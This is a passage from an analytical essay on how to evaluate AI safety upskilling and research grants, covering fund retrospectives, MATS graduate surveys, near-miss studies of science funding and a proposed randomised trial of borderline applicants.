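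Neither example resembles six months of self-study, and Sempere counted only one upskilling grant among the others. Several grants paid for conferences and workshops, which generally took place as planned. Individuals did better than organisations, though there were few organisations. Most of the people with a research direction produced something visible. Those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans, but Sempere admitted that this might be hindsight.

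The finding most relevant to newcomers is that people with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. Someone else who had read the private version of the review agreed, and distinguished people who had already produced something valuable from people who merely looked prestigious. Sempere thought this suggested that people could work on something for free, show they can do it and get paid later. A funder who relied on that path would miss anyone who can't afford to work for free, which is the problem small grants are supposed to solve. Sempere gave no separate figures for experienced and inexperienced people, and 17 rated grants would have been too few to measure the difference well.

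People disagreed about whether the overall result was good. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. Another reader pointed out that six grants had done better than expected and six worse, as one would hope if the fund had judged its applicants accurately. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because Sempere had to infer the fund's expectations from its published reasons for each grant.

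The categories also don't measure how large the successes were. A single grant in the top row might be worth more than the other 22 together, and under hits-based giving that grant would matter far more than the difference between 48% and 74%.

### The LTFF's missing retrospective

The LTFF made many more study grants in 2022, so a later review could have revealed much more about beginners. In 2023 a reader of the report by Bergal and colleagues asked what fraction of upskilling recipients were doing useful work in the field several years later. The fund replied that it had nothing public but was evaluating past grants, upskilling grants in particular. It was trying to work with outside groups to reduce bias and hoped to share figures within a few months.

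Its own quick checks suggested that the grants were "often pretty useful for accelerating people", including into work outside the area they had studied. Someone in the discussion said that knowing the success rate would affect how often they recommended self-study.

A year later, one of the fund's managers wrote that the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but was unhappy with the results, and that finding a better approach should be a priority for the next six months. The fund doesn't appear to have published a retrospective after that either. When EA Funds announced the fund's closure in August 2026, it gave no figures on what recipients went on to do.

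Recipients sent in progress reports every six months, which gave the managers some of the information they needed and helped them decide on further grants. Donors couldn't see these reports.

Without a proper evaluation, outsiders drew their own conclusions from the public database. In *Review of Past Grants*, Nicolae (2024) described a $100,000 grant for an educational video game that hadn't appeared after almost two years. Nicolae also claimed to have found many other poor results, including independent researchers who had published no papers and people who had needed a lot of money to change careers. But Nicolae didn't say how many grants had gone badly or well, and a lack of papers is a poor test of a grant for studying. A fund manager asked for Nicolae's list so that the fund could compare it with its internal reports. In the discussion under the review, a manager also said that recipients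 whose projects failed usually seemed overworked compared with people in similar jobs, so disappointing results didn't generally mean they hadn't tried.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommended the LTFF, but the summary has no figures on how earlier recipients had turned out. It recommended the fund because it had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. These are sensible things to check, but they concern how the fund made decisions. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it examined, much of that on planning and correspondence.

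### The results that funders publicise

The LTFF reported some individual outcomes. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues write that Gabriel Mukobi used his grant towards his master's degree at Stanford. He spent more time on research instead of taking part-time jobs, produced several publications and got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to. He finished three months early, so he didn't need all the money. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant for computing led to a published paper and a set of tests. The paper found that models trained to judge whether an answer follows instructions instead tended to favour personas that resemble text from the internet.

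These are good results for the money, especially Clymer's. But the fund chose to highlight these few grants out of the 159 in that report, and the results cover what people had done by the end of a grant or soon after.

Zhang also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers whom the fund paid to work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a neural network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Zhang thought that both the independents' and Anthropic's work on this method was among the most meaningful progress of 2023. A senior figure in the field strongly disagreed about the independents' share. They thought Anthropic's research was much more valuable because it gave other people enough evidence to build on, while the independent work hadn't settled the question. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic hired someone more easily than they can judge what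 that person's research was worth.

Manifund published a similar selection in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), where Richardson picked out three successful grants and called the assessments "low-confidence hot takes". Two of the grants went to teams. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues received $143,200 to explore a new approach to interpretability and went on to found Timaeus, a research organisation. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, received $37,000, and its audience roughly doubled to 51,000 subscribers.

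The third is closer to an independent research grant. Two regrantors gave Gavin Leech $9,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. He finished it, though it got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous edition. One of the two regrantors was less sure than Richardson that it had been a particularly good grant. Leech had already written the earlier edition, so even this grant didn't go to a beginner.

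BlueDot will eventually have far more outcomes to report than any of these funders, but its grants are still too recent.

### Six careers in public view

Coefficient Giving profiled four of its recipients, following them for longer than most funders do. Alexandra Souly's grant let her leave Microsoft, spend a summer studying and take a master's degree in machine learning at University College London. She then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where she helped write StrongREJECT, a widely used test of whether people can trick a model into answering harmful requests. She has since joined the UK's AI Security Institute, where she looks for signs that the most advanced models are misaligned. Her grant paid for a degree as well as self-study, so her case is weak evidence of what someone could do with six months of self-study alone.

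Bryce Cai planned to use his grant for study, though it also paid for a week at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. He replaced the study plan with an internship at SecureBio, where he built tests of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins. He now works there full-time on evaluations and safeguards that AI companies and governments use.

During four months of part-time study and internships, Robi Rahman wrote software to identify endangered animals and helped research Stanford's annual report on the state of AI. From 2023 to 2025 he was a data scientist at Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power and money behind advanced models. He now works on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team.

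After his year at two research groups, Cecil Abungu received a second grant in late 2021 for a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge. He has combined the PhD with work for ILINA, a programme that trains people in Africa to do AI governance research. Coefficient also funds ILINA, so his career has continued to depend partly on the funder of his first grant.

Two people on the LTFF's 2022–23 list have also become well known. Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 in February 2022 for AI safety research, and another $50,000 that May to test a way of getting promising people into the field faster. In 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Joseph Bloom now works at the AI Security Institute. Anthropic mentioned his work in a research update within a few months of his first grant.

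None of Coefficient's four recipients went straight from studying alone to a research job. Each first spent time at a university, in an internship or in a research group, where others could teach them and see their work. A grant may therefore be most useful when it gets someone to a place that can train them, even if they produce little on their own.

They also had good timing. Souly, Bloom and Jay Bailey all ended up at the AI Security Institute. The British government had only just created the institute's predecessor, which hired Bailey in late 2023 and needed people with this sort of background. Someone equally able who finished a grant two years earlier couldn't have applied there because it didn't exist yet.

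These six people are not a representative sample of recipients, because Coefficient chose four of them for having done well and the other two are easy to find for the same reason. If Coefficient had funded 200 people, it could have published the same four profiles whether 150 of them had made similar progress or only ten had. Even a complete list of successes wouldn't show whether the grants caused these careers.

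### What MATS found when it asked its graduates

MATS has surveyed a more complete group. After its ten-week main programme, participants can apply to continue their research for another four months. In 2024, 50 applied and 36 were accepted. They needed their mentor's endorsement and a strong research plan, and had to secure their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. The survey therefore covers many recipients of individual grants, though they had already been through a selective programme and could still call on mentors and research managers.

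About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 told MATS what they were doing. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some work related to it, and three (17%) had no paid work.

| | LTFF grants, 2018–19 | MATS extension, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| When measured | at least two years after the grant | about five months after the programme |
| What counts as success | met or beat expectations | full-time work on AI safety |
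| Successes found | 11 | 11 |
| Total in the group | 23 | 36 |
| No information | 6 | 18 |
| Possible range | 48–74% | 31–81% |

The MATS range is wider because half of the group didn't answer the survey. Some may have been too busy with new jobs, and others may not have wanted to report that they were unemployed. By the same reasoning, between 8% and 58% of the whole group had no paid work. The extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't show that the true figure for full-time work is close to 61%.

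"Full-time on AI safety" also covers several situations. A third of those who answered were doing independent research, which usually means living on another grant, and 22% were doing PhDs. MATS gives the share working at established safety organisations as 6% (one person) in its summary and about 17% (three people) later on. Either way, few had moved into the kind of job that most of them wanted. Some had hoped to work on safety at a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone succeeding. One person joined such a company, but in a technical role unrelated to safety.

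Participants were much more successful at producing research. About 75% published their results in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase. MATS reports that 57% had a conference or other peer-reviewed paper, but describes this in one place as a share of those who published and in another as a share of the whole group, so the figure for the whole group is either about 43% or 57%. By their own judgement, a third of participants fell short of their original goals, a third met them and a third exceeded them.

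MATS was worried about the three people without work and considered their situation partly its own failure. It attributed such cases to a lack of backup plans, difficulty moving from a supervised programme into a job and, for some, too little technical skill. It planned to identify people at risk earlier and give them more career coaching. A funder that only pays a stipend may never learn that a recipient needs this help.

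Complete beginners working alone would probably have done worse, because MATS had selected these people twice and they had mentors who could recommend them. But five months is a short time to find a job in a small field, and some of the unemployed may have found one later. The comparison with Sempere's review is even weaker, because a researcher who finished the funded project and then left the field would count as a success in Sempere's table and a failure in MATS's. Someone who abandoned the project and found a safety job would probably count as a success in both.

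### How to trace a whole cohort

The LTFF's list of grants from January 2022 to April 2023 is the best public starting point for a larger study. It includes dozens of grants to learners and independent researchers, who have now had more than three years to enter the field or leave it.

An evaluator should first decide which grants to include from their descriptions alone, before looking anyone up. A reasonable rule would include stipends for individuals to study, do research or change careers in AI safety or governance, and exclude organisations, events, equipment and doctoral funding. Some grants on the list would still be hard to classify, such as $745 to help someone take part in a course and $180,000 for a year of research by John Wentworth, who already had a strong reputation. To study people without a track record, the evaluator would also have to check what each person had published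 before the award and exclude those with substantial earlier work.

Counting people is better than counting grants, because someone who received several grants would otherwise be counted several times. At least a dozen names appear more than once on the list, including Max Kaufmann, who appears three times under two versions of his first name. Rahman is also on the list, with $4,000 for community building in August 2022, so both the LTFF and Coefficient could count him as a success.

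The evaluator should then check everyone at the same interval after their grant ended, because looking everybody up today would give the first recipients on the list nearly five years and the last little more than three and a half. Public CVs usually include dates, so they should show what most people were doing one year and three years afterwards. Both dates are useful. At one year, Souly might have been a student and Abungu between research posts, while three years is long enough to see whether people who found a job quickly have stayed in the field.

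The outcomes need definitions as well. It would be misleading to combine a permanent job with another six-month grant, because a second grant may only show that the same funder still likes the person. At a minimum, the evaluator could separate these:

- a job in AI safety or governance
- a degree on a relevant subject
- independent research on another grant
- work that makes AI more capable
- other work, or none
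- no information

Two people should independently classify the records of at least some of the cohort. If they often disagree about what counts as a safety job, the final percentage will depend heavily on who classified the records.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than the definitions. The published list leaves out the 52 recipients who asked the fund not to report their grants, and it gives an amount and a purpose but no name for almost 70 other grants. An outsider therefore can't identify the recipients of more than a third of the 327 grants.

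The problem may be slightly worse for beginners. Ten of the about 28 entries that mention upskilling or "skilling up" are anonymous, compared with roughly a quarter of the whole list. One fund manager was especially sympathetic to requests for privacy from people very early in their careers, who might not want a small grant to link them publicly to a movement while they were still deciding what to do.

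Suppose a cohort contains 100 people, of whom 35 are anonymous. The evaluator searches for the other 65 and finds 50, of whom 35 now work in AI safety. The success rate is 70% among the people found, but for the whole cohort it could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. Finding all 15 missing people would narrow that range, but it would still span 35 percentage points because of the anonymous recipients.

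The fund could produce a much better estimate because it knows who the anonymous recipients are, and it wouldn't need to contact everyone. If it picked 30 of the 100 at random, kept trying until each of them answered, and found that 18 worked in AI safety, its estimate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Those 30 complete answers would be more informative than the quick search of 65 people. The fund would have to choose the 30 before looking at any results and avoid replacing those who were slow to reply.

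Such a study would be cheap compared with the grants. One commenter proposed that funds spend 2% of their money on outside evaluation. Of the $12.16 million the LTFF paid out in this period, that would be about $243,000, or more than $700 a grant. Another suggested sending recipients a form that showed them their application and asked how the work had gone, with a person checking some of the answers at random. This would cost even less, but recipients who want another grant have a reason to overstate how well the last one went.

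Totals would be enough for donors and future applicants, so nobody needs to publish a list of failures. Each category would have to be large enough that readers couldn't work out who was in it. Sempere shared the individual assessments with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them useful, but made almost none of the assessments public. Most recipients had taken a reasonable risk in good faith, and a public verdict based on a quick search could harm someone if it was wrong.

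Newer funders can avoid much of the work of tracing recipients by asking at the start for permission to contact them later. Lundin plans quarterly reports explaining the Transformative AI Fund's decisions, but these won't necessarily track what happens to recipients. BlueDot already tells recipients of its larger grants that it may contact them again. If in 2028 it asked everyone who finished a grant in 2026 the same few questions, it would have results for many more beginners than the LTFF ever funded.

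## Whether the grant made the difference

When someone who studied on a grant is working in AI safety three years later, there are three possible explanations. The funder may have picked a person who would have entered the field anyway. The money may have bought months of study that the person couldn't otherwise afford. Or the award itself may have helped, by encouraging the recipient to keep going or by impressing the next funder or employer. More than one can be true of the same person, but they predict different outcomes for similar applicants whom the fund turned down.

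| Explanation | Equally promising applicants who were rejected | Where a gap should appear |
|---|---|---|
| The funder picked well | do about as well | nowhere |
| The money bought time and skill | do worse, unless they find money elsewhere | in skills and finished work, then in jobs |
| The award opened doors | do equally good work but get fewer chances | in jobs and later grants |

If a grant helps people mostly by leading to other opportunities, a funder might do much of the same good at almost no cost by sending applicants who nearly won a letter saying so.

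Nobody in AI safety seems to have published a comparison of people who received support with similar people who didn't. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants, and those that discussed what would have happened without the programme had only asked their participants.

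### What recipients think would have happened

Bryce Cai, who moved into AI safety with a grant from Coefficient Giving, estimated that the move would have happened several months later without it. If so, the grant added several months of work to the field rather than a whole career. If the delay would have been four months and 20 years of Cai's work are worth $1 million, those four months are worth about $17,000, which is less than many of these grants. If AI is advancing so fast that the whole $1 million of value comes from the next three years of work, four months are worth about $111,000.

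Cecil Abungu said that without his second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his PhD. The grant may have changed how much time he had for research rather than whether he entered the field.

MATS has asked its graduates more systematically. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, cited a survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines those two answers. Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and suspects that such motivated people would have entered the field anyway. Some of them may have needed a mentor more than money, so their answer doesn't show that the whole programme was unnecessary, but it is more worrying for a funder that offers only a stipend.

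Recipients can easily overestimate how much a grant helped them. They may be grateful or want another grant, or they may think they would have given up after one rejection when they would have applied to other funders. They can also underestimate it. Someone who has succeeded may believe they would have managed without the grant, and if an employer called them because of it, they rarely find out.

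Their estimates can also credit several funders with the same success. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. The LTFF had also funded him before he co-founded Apollo. If he needed both, each funder can truthfully say that Apollo depended on its support, but adding their claims together counts Apollo twice.

Funders still rely on this kind of evidence. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient's staff, argues from surveys, conversations and general principles that such funding has had "large and predictable effects". The survey results may well be accurate, but they can't show what happened to the people Coefficient rejected.

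### Comparing near misses with narrow wins

Suppose a fund ranks 200 applicants and has money for 80. The evaluators could barely tell applicant 80, who gets a grant, from applicant 81, who doesn't. People just above and just below the cutoff should have similar prospects, so if those above it do much better later, the grant is probably the reason. Stronger applicants tend to do better throughout the ranking, so researchers look for a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity. It works only if the fund awards grants by rank and nobody changes the ranking to get a favourite funded.

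*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared researchers who narrowly won or narrowly lost a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won the next grant up, for mid-career researchers, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. The winners also received about €180,000 more in later grants over eight years. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But there was no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff.

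The grant therefore helped careers without measurably improving research, which fits the idea that awards lead to further opportunities. Part of the gap between winners and losers arose because fewer losers chose to apply for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of winners. Bol and colleagues found that this wasn't because the losers had left academia or the country. About 25% of the losers who applied were successful. At that rate, if losers had applied as often as winners, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, which would have closed nearly a third of the gap.

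*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a later study of 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, found a much smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early funding won more later, compared with 15% of those who hadn't. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants. A funder that compared its recipients with everyone it had rejected could overestimate the effect of its grants in the same way.

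Rejection can even seem to help. In 2019 Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared 623 early-career scientists who had narrowly missed a major grant from the NIH, the US health research funder, with 561 who had narrowly won one, worth $1.3 million on average. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 13 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1% of the near-miss scientists' papers over the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

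Wang, Jones and Wang argued that weaker scientists dropping out couldn't explain the whole difference, so rejection had probably improved some of those who persevered. The six-funder study suggests a simpler explanation, which is that rejected scientists are more likely to apply again if their work is already well cited. One of its reviewers noted that the apparent benefit of rejection seemed to come from only one of the six funders. An AI safety funder that followed only the rejected applicants who stayed in the field could make rejection look useful in the same way.

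The closest match to a stipend is the NIH's postdoctoral fellowship, which pays young scientists for up to three years. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, estimated that winning one led to about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Their earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2007), used 13,462 applications for the fellowship. It also looked at NIH research grants averaging $1.7 million and found little or no effect on how much the recipients published, possibly because established scientists who were turned down could find another funder or rely on a colleague's grant.

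NIH staff don't always fund the fellowships in order of score. For this reason, *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of the same fellowships, warns that the near-miss method doesn't fit many science funders. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared winners with rejected applicants in a Russian medical programme and found no effect on research output.

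The best evidence that money itself can matter comes from small energy companies. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied companies that applied to the US Department of Energy for first-stage grants of up to $150,000, which paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Officials ranked the applicants without knowing how many would win, so they couldn't deliberately place a favourite just high enough to get a grant. In an earlier version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), Howell estimated that a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

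Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report on the same programme, found that the first grant also increased revenue by 15% and staff by 19%, with larger effects for young companies. Second-stage grants of up to $1 million had no significant effect on growth. This doesn't prove that large grants are useless, because many of the best companies may never have applied for one. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40% of first-stage winners didn't apply for the second stage, disproportionately those that had raised venture capital.

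Howell concluded that her results probably weren't due to investors treating the first grant as a sign of quality. Her findings therefore favour the second explanation, while the Dutch findings favour the third.

### What carries over to self-study stipends

A beginner with no savings is in some ways like Howell's young companies, for which the first grant mattered most. If the comparison holds, $30,000 that lets someone leave a job for the first time should make more of a difference than the same amount given to someone who already has several funders. The NIH results also suggest that a grant does less when people can easily find money elsewhere.

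The size of these effects doesn't carry over to upskilling grants. Over 90% of the NIH applicants published something within five years, whether or not they won a grant, but many applicants for upskilling grants might do no AI safety work at all without one. A stipend could therefore make a bigger difference to them, or none if they aren't suited to research. The Dutch programme is the main source of funding for that country's young scientists, and universities know what winning means. A grant from a small fund for six months of living costs would impress fewer employers, though it might help the recipient get funding from other AI safety funders.

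Near-miss studies compare winning with losing, not with never applying. If losing discourages people, part of the gap between winners and losers is harm to the losers. Suppose 40% of winners and 30% of losers enter the field, but 35% of both groups would have entered if the fund hadn't existed. Each grant then raises one person's chance of entering by five percentage points, and each rejection lowers another's by the same amount. A fund that rejected two such applicants for every one it supported would, on balance, reduce the number of people entering the field. These numbers are invented, but the Dutch losers' reluctance to apply again makes the problem plausible. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing.

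The method also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, objected that a typical course is mostly for its three best participants, who may have more impact than the other 12 combined. Answering a similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the strongest people are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both points are reasonable, and nobody has the data to show which matters more. For a funder deciding whether to make a few more grants, the effect on borderline applicants is the right one to measure.

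A near-miss study using the LTFF's old scores could be biased because its managers knew the threshold, unlike the officials in Howell's study. A manager who liked an applicant could score them just high enough to pass. Another option is to compare applicants with similar scores before and after the fund raised its bar in November 2022, but FTX collapsed in the same month, so later applicants also faced a different job market.

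### A trial with 200 applicants

A funder could avoid these problems by deciding borderline cases at random. The lottery would be designed to find out what effect the grants have, rather than to save evaluators' time.

1. The fund announces that a draw may decide borderline cases, and asks applicants for permission to check on their careers later.
2. Evaluators accept the strongest applications and reject the weakest as usual, then choose 200 near the bar.
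3. The fund publishes its definition of success, such as a job or relevant degree in AI safety or governance, and how it will analyse the results.
4. It draws 100 people for grants, and tells the other 100 that they passed the evaluation but lost the draw.
5. Two years later, someone who doesn't know who won records what all 200 are doing.

The analysis has to keep everyone in their original group, including winners who turned the grant down. Otherwise the two groups would no longer be comparable.

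Even if the grants did nothing, luck would produce some gap between the groups. The standard error measures how large such chance variation typically is. If the shares working in the field are p₁ and p₂, and each group has n people, it is:

**√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]**

Suppose 30% of the losers are working in the field after two years. The table shows what the fund could conclude from different results among the winners. The costs are based on $30,000 for each grant plus $1,000 for its evaluation.

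| Winners in the field | Gap in standard errors | Plausible range for the true effect | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.8 | −8 to +18 points | $620,000 |
| 40% | 1.5 | −3 to +23 points | $310,000 |
| 50% | 2.9 | +7 to +33 points | $155,000 |

If the grants made no difference, a gap as large as 30% versus 50% would occur in about one trial in 300. A gap as large as 30% versus 40% would occur in about one in seven, so the fund couldn't rule out luck. But the smaller gap wouldn't show that the grants failed, either. At $310,000 per added person, they might be an excellent use of money, and even a five-point effect could be worthwhile if the added people were good enough.

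To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect, the fund would need about 350 people in each group. BlueDot had made only 84 of its larger career transition grants by late 2026, so several funders would probably have to run the trial together. To follow up, they could pay all 700 people $50 each to answer a short survey, as one commenter on Thomas-Walters's post suggested for rejected applicants. That would cost $35,000, compared with the $10.5 million they would be spending anyway on 350 grants.

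The losers could apply elsewhere. Suppose a grant raises someone's chance of entering the field from 30% to 50%, but 40 of the 100 losers get a similar grant from another funder. Then 38% of the losers enter the field, and the gap between winners and losers shrinks from 20 points to 12. The fund would learn what its own money adds when other funders exist, but it would underestimate what a stipend does for someone who can't get one elsewhere, so it should ask both groups about their other funding.

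The same trial could help separate the second and third explanations. After six months, the fund could give everyone the same short research task and have someone mark the results without knowing who had won. If the winners did better, the money had probably improved their skills. If both groups did equally well but the winners got more interviews, the award itself had probably helped them get those interviews. The losers could also tell employers that they had passed the evaluation, so any advantage from the fund's approval alone should be smaller than usual.

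A trial like this still wouldn't measure how much the whole field gained. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If a winner beats a loser to an organisation's only opening, the trial would record one more success among the winners and one fewer among the losers, but the organisation would have hired one person either way. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers whom else they considered and what they would have done without the person they hired.

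### Is it fair to refuse people at random?

One commenter on Thomas-Walters's post called random selection "ethically a bit savage", especially at a critical point in someone's career. A fund that believes its grants help people would be deliberately withholding that help from some applicants, and the best applicant in the group might not get a grant.

But a fund short of money has to turn away people near the bar anyway, as the LTFF did in 2023. A draw among such applicants gives out the same number of grants, though some go to different people than the managers would have chosen. If the managers can't reliably tell which of these applicants are stronger, the applicants as a group lose little. The fund should still tell everyone about the draw before they apply, and nobody should resign from a job before hearing the result.

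Kidd had a different objection to randomising admission to MATS. He expects very advanced AI within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and doesn't want to give mentors weaker participants. He also thought 6 to 18 months was a long time to wait for results. The concern about mentors is weaker for small grants, because a stipend doesn't take up a mentor's time. The delay is still a drawback, but a fund could check on people after six months and a year, and it would keep making grants in the meantime.

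The argument from scarcity fails when a fund can afford everyone above its bar, because a draw would deny grants to people who would otherwise have received them. Such a fund could instead hold the draw among applicants just below the bar and fund half of them. Nobody would be worse off, because all of them would otherwise have been rejected, and the fund would find out whether its bar was too high.
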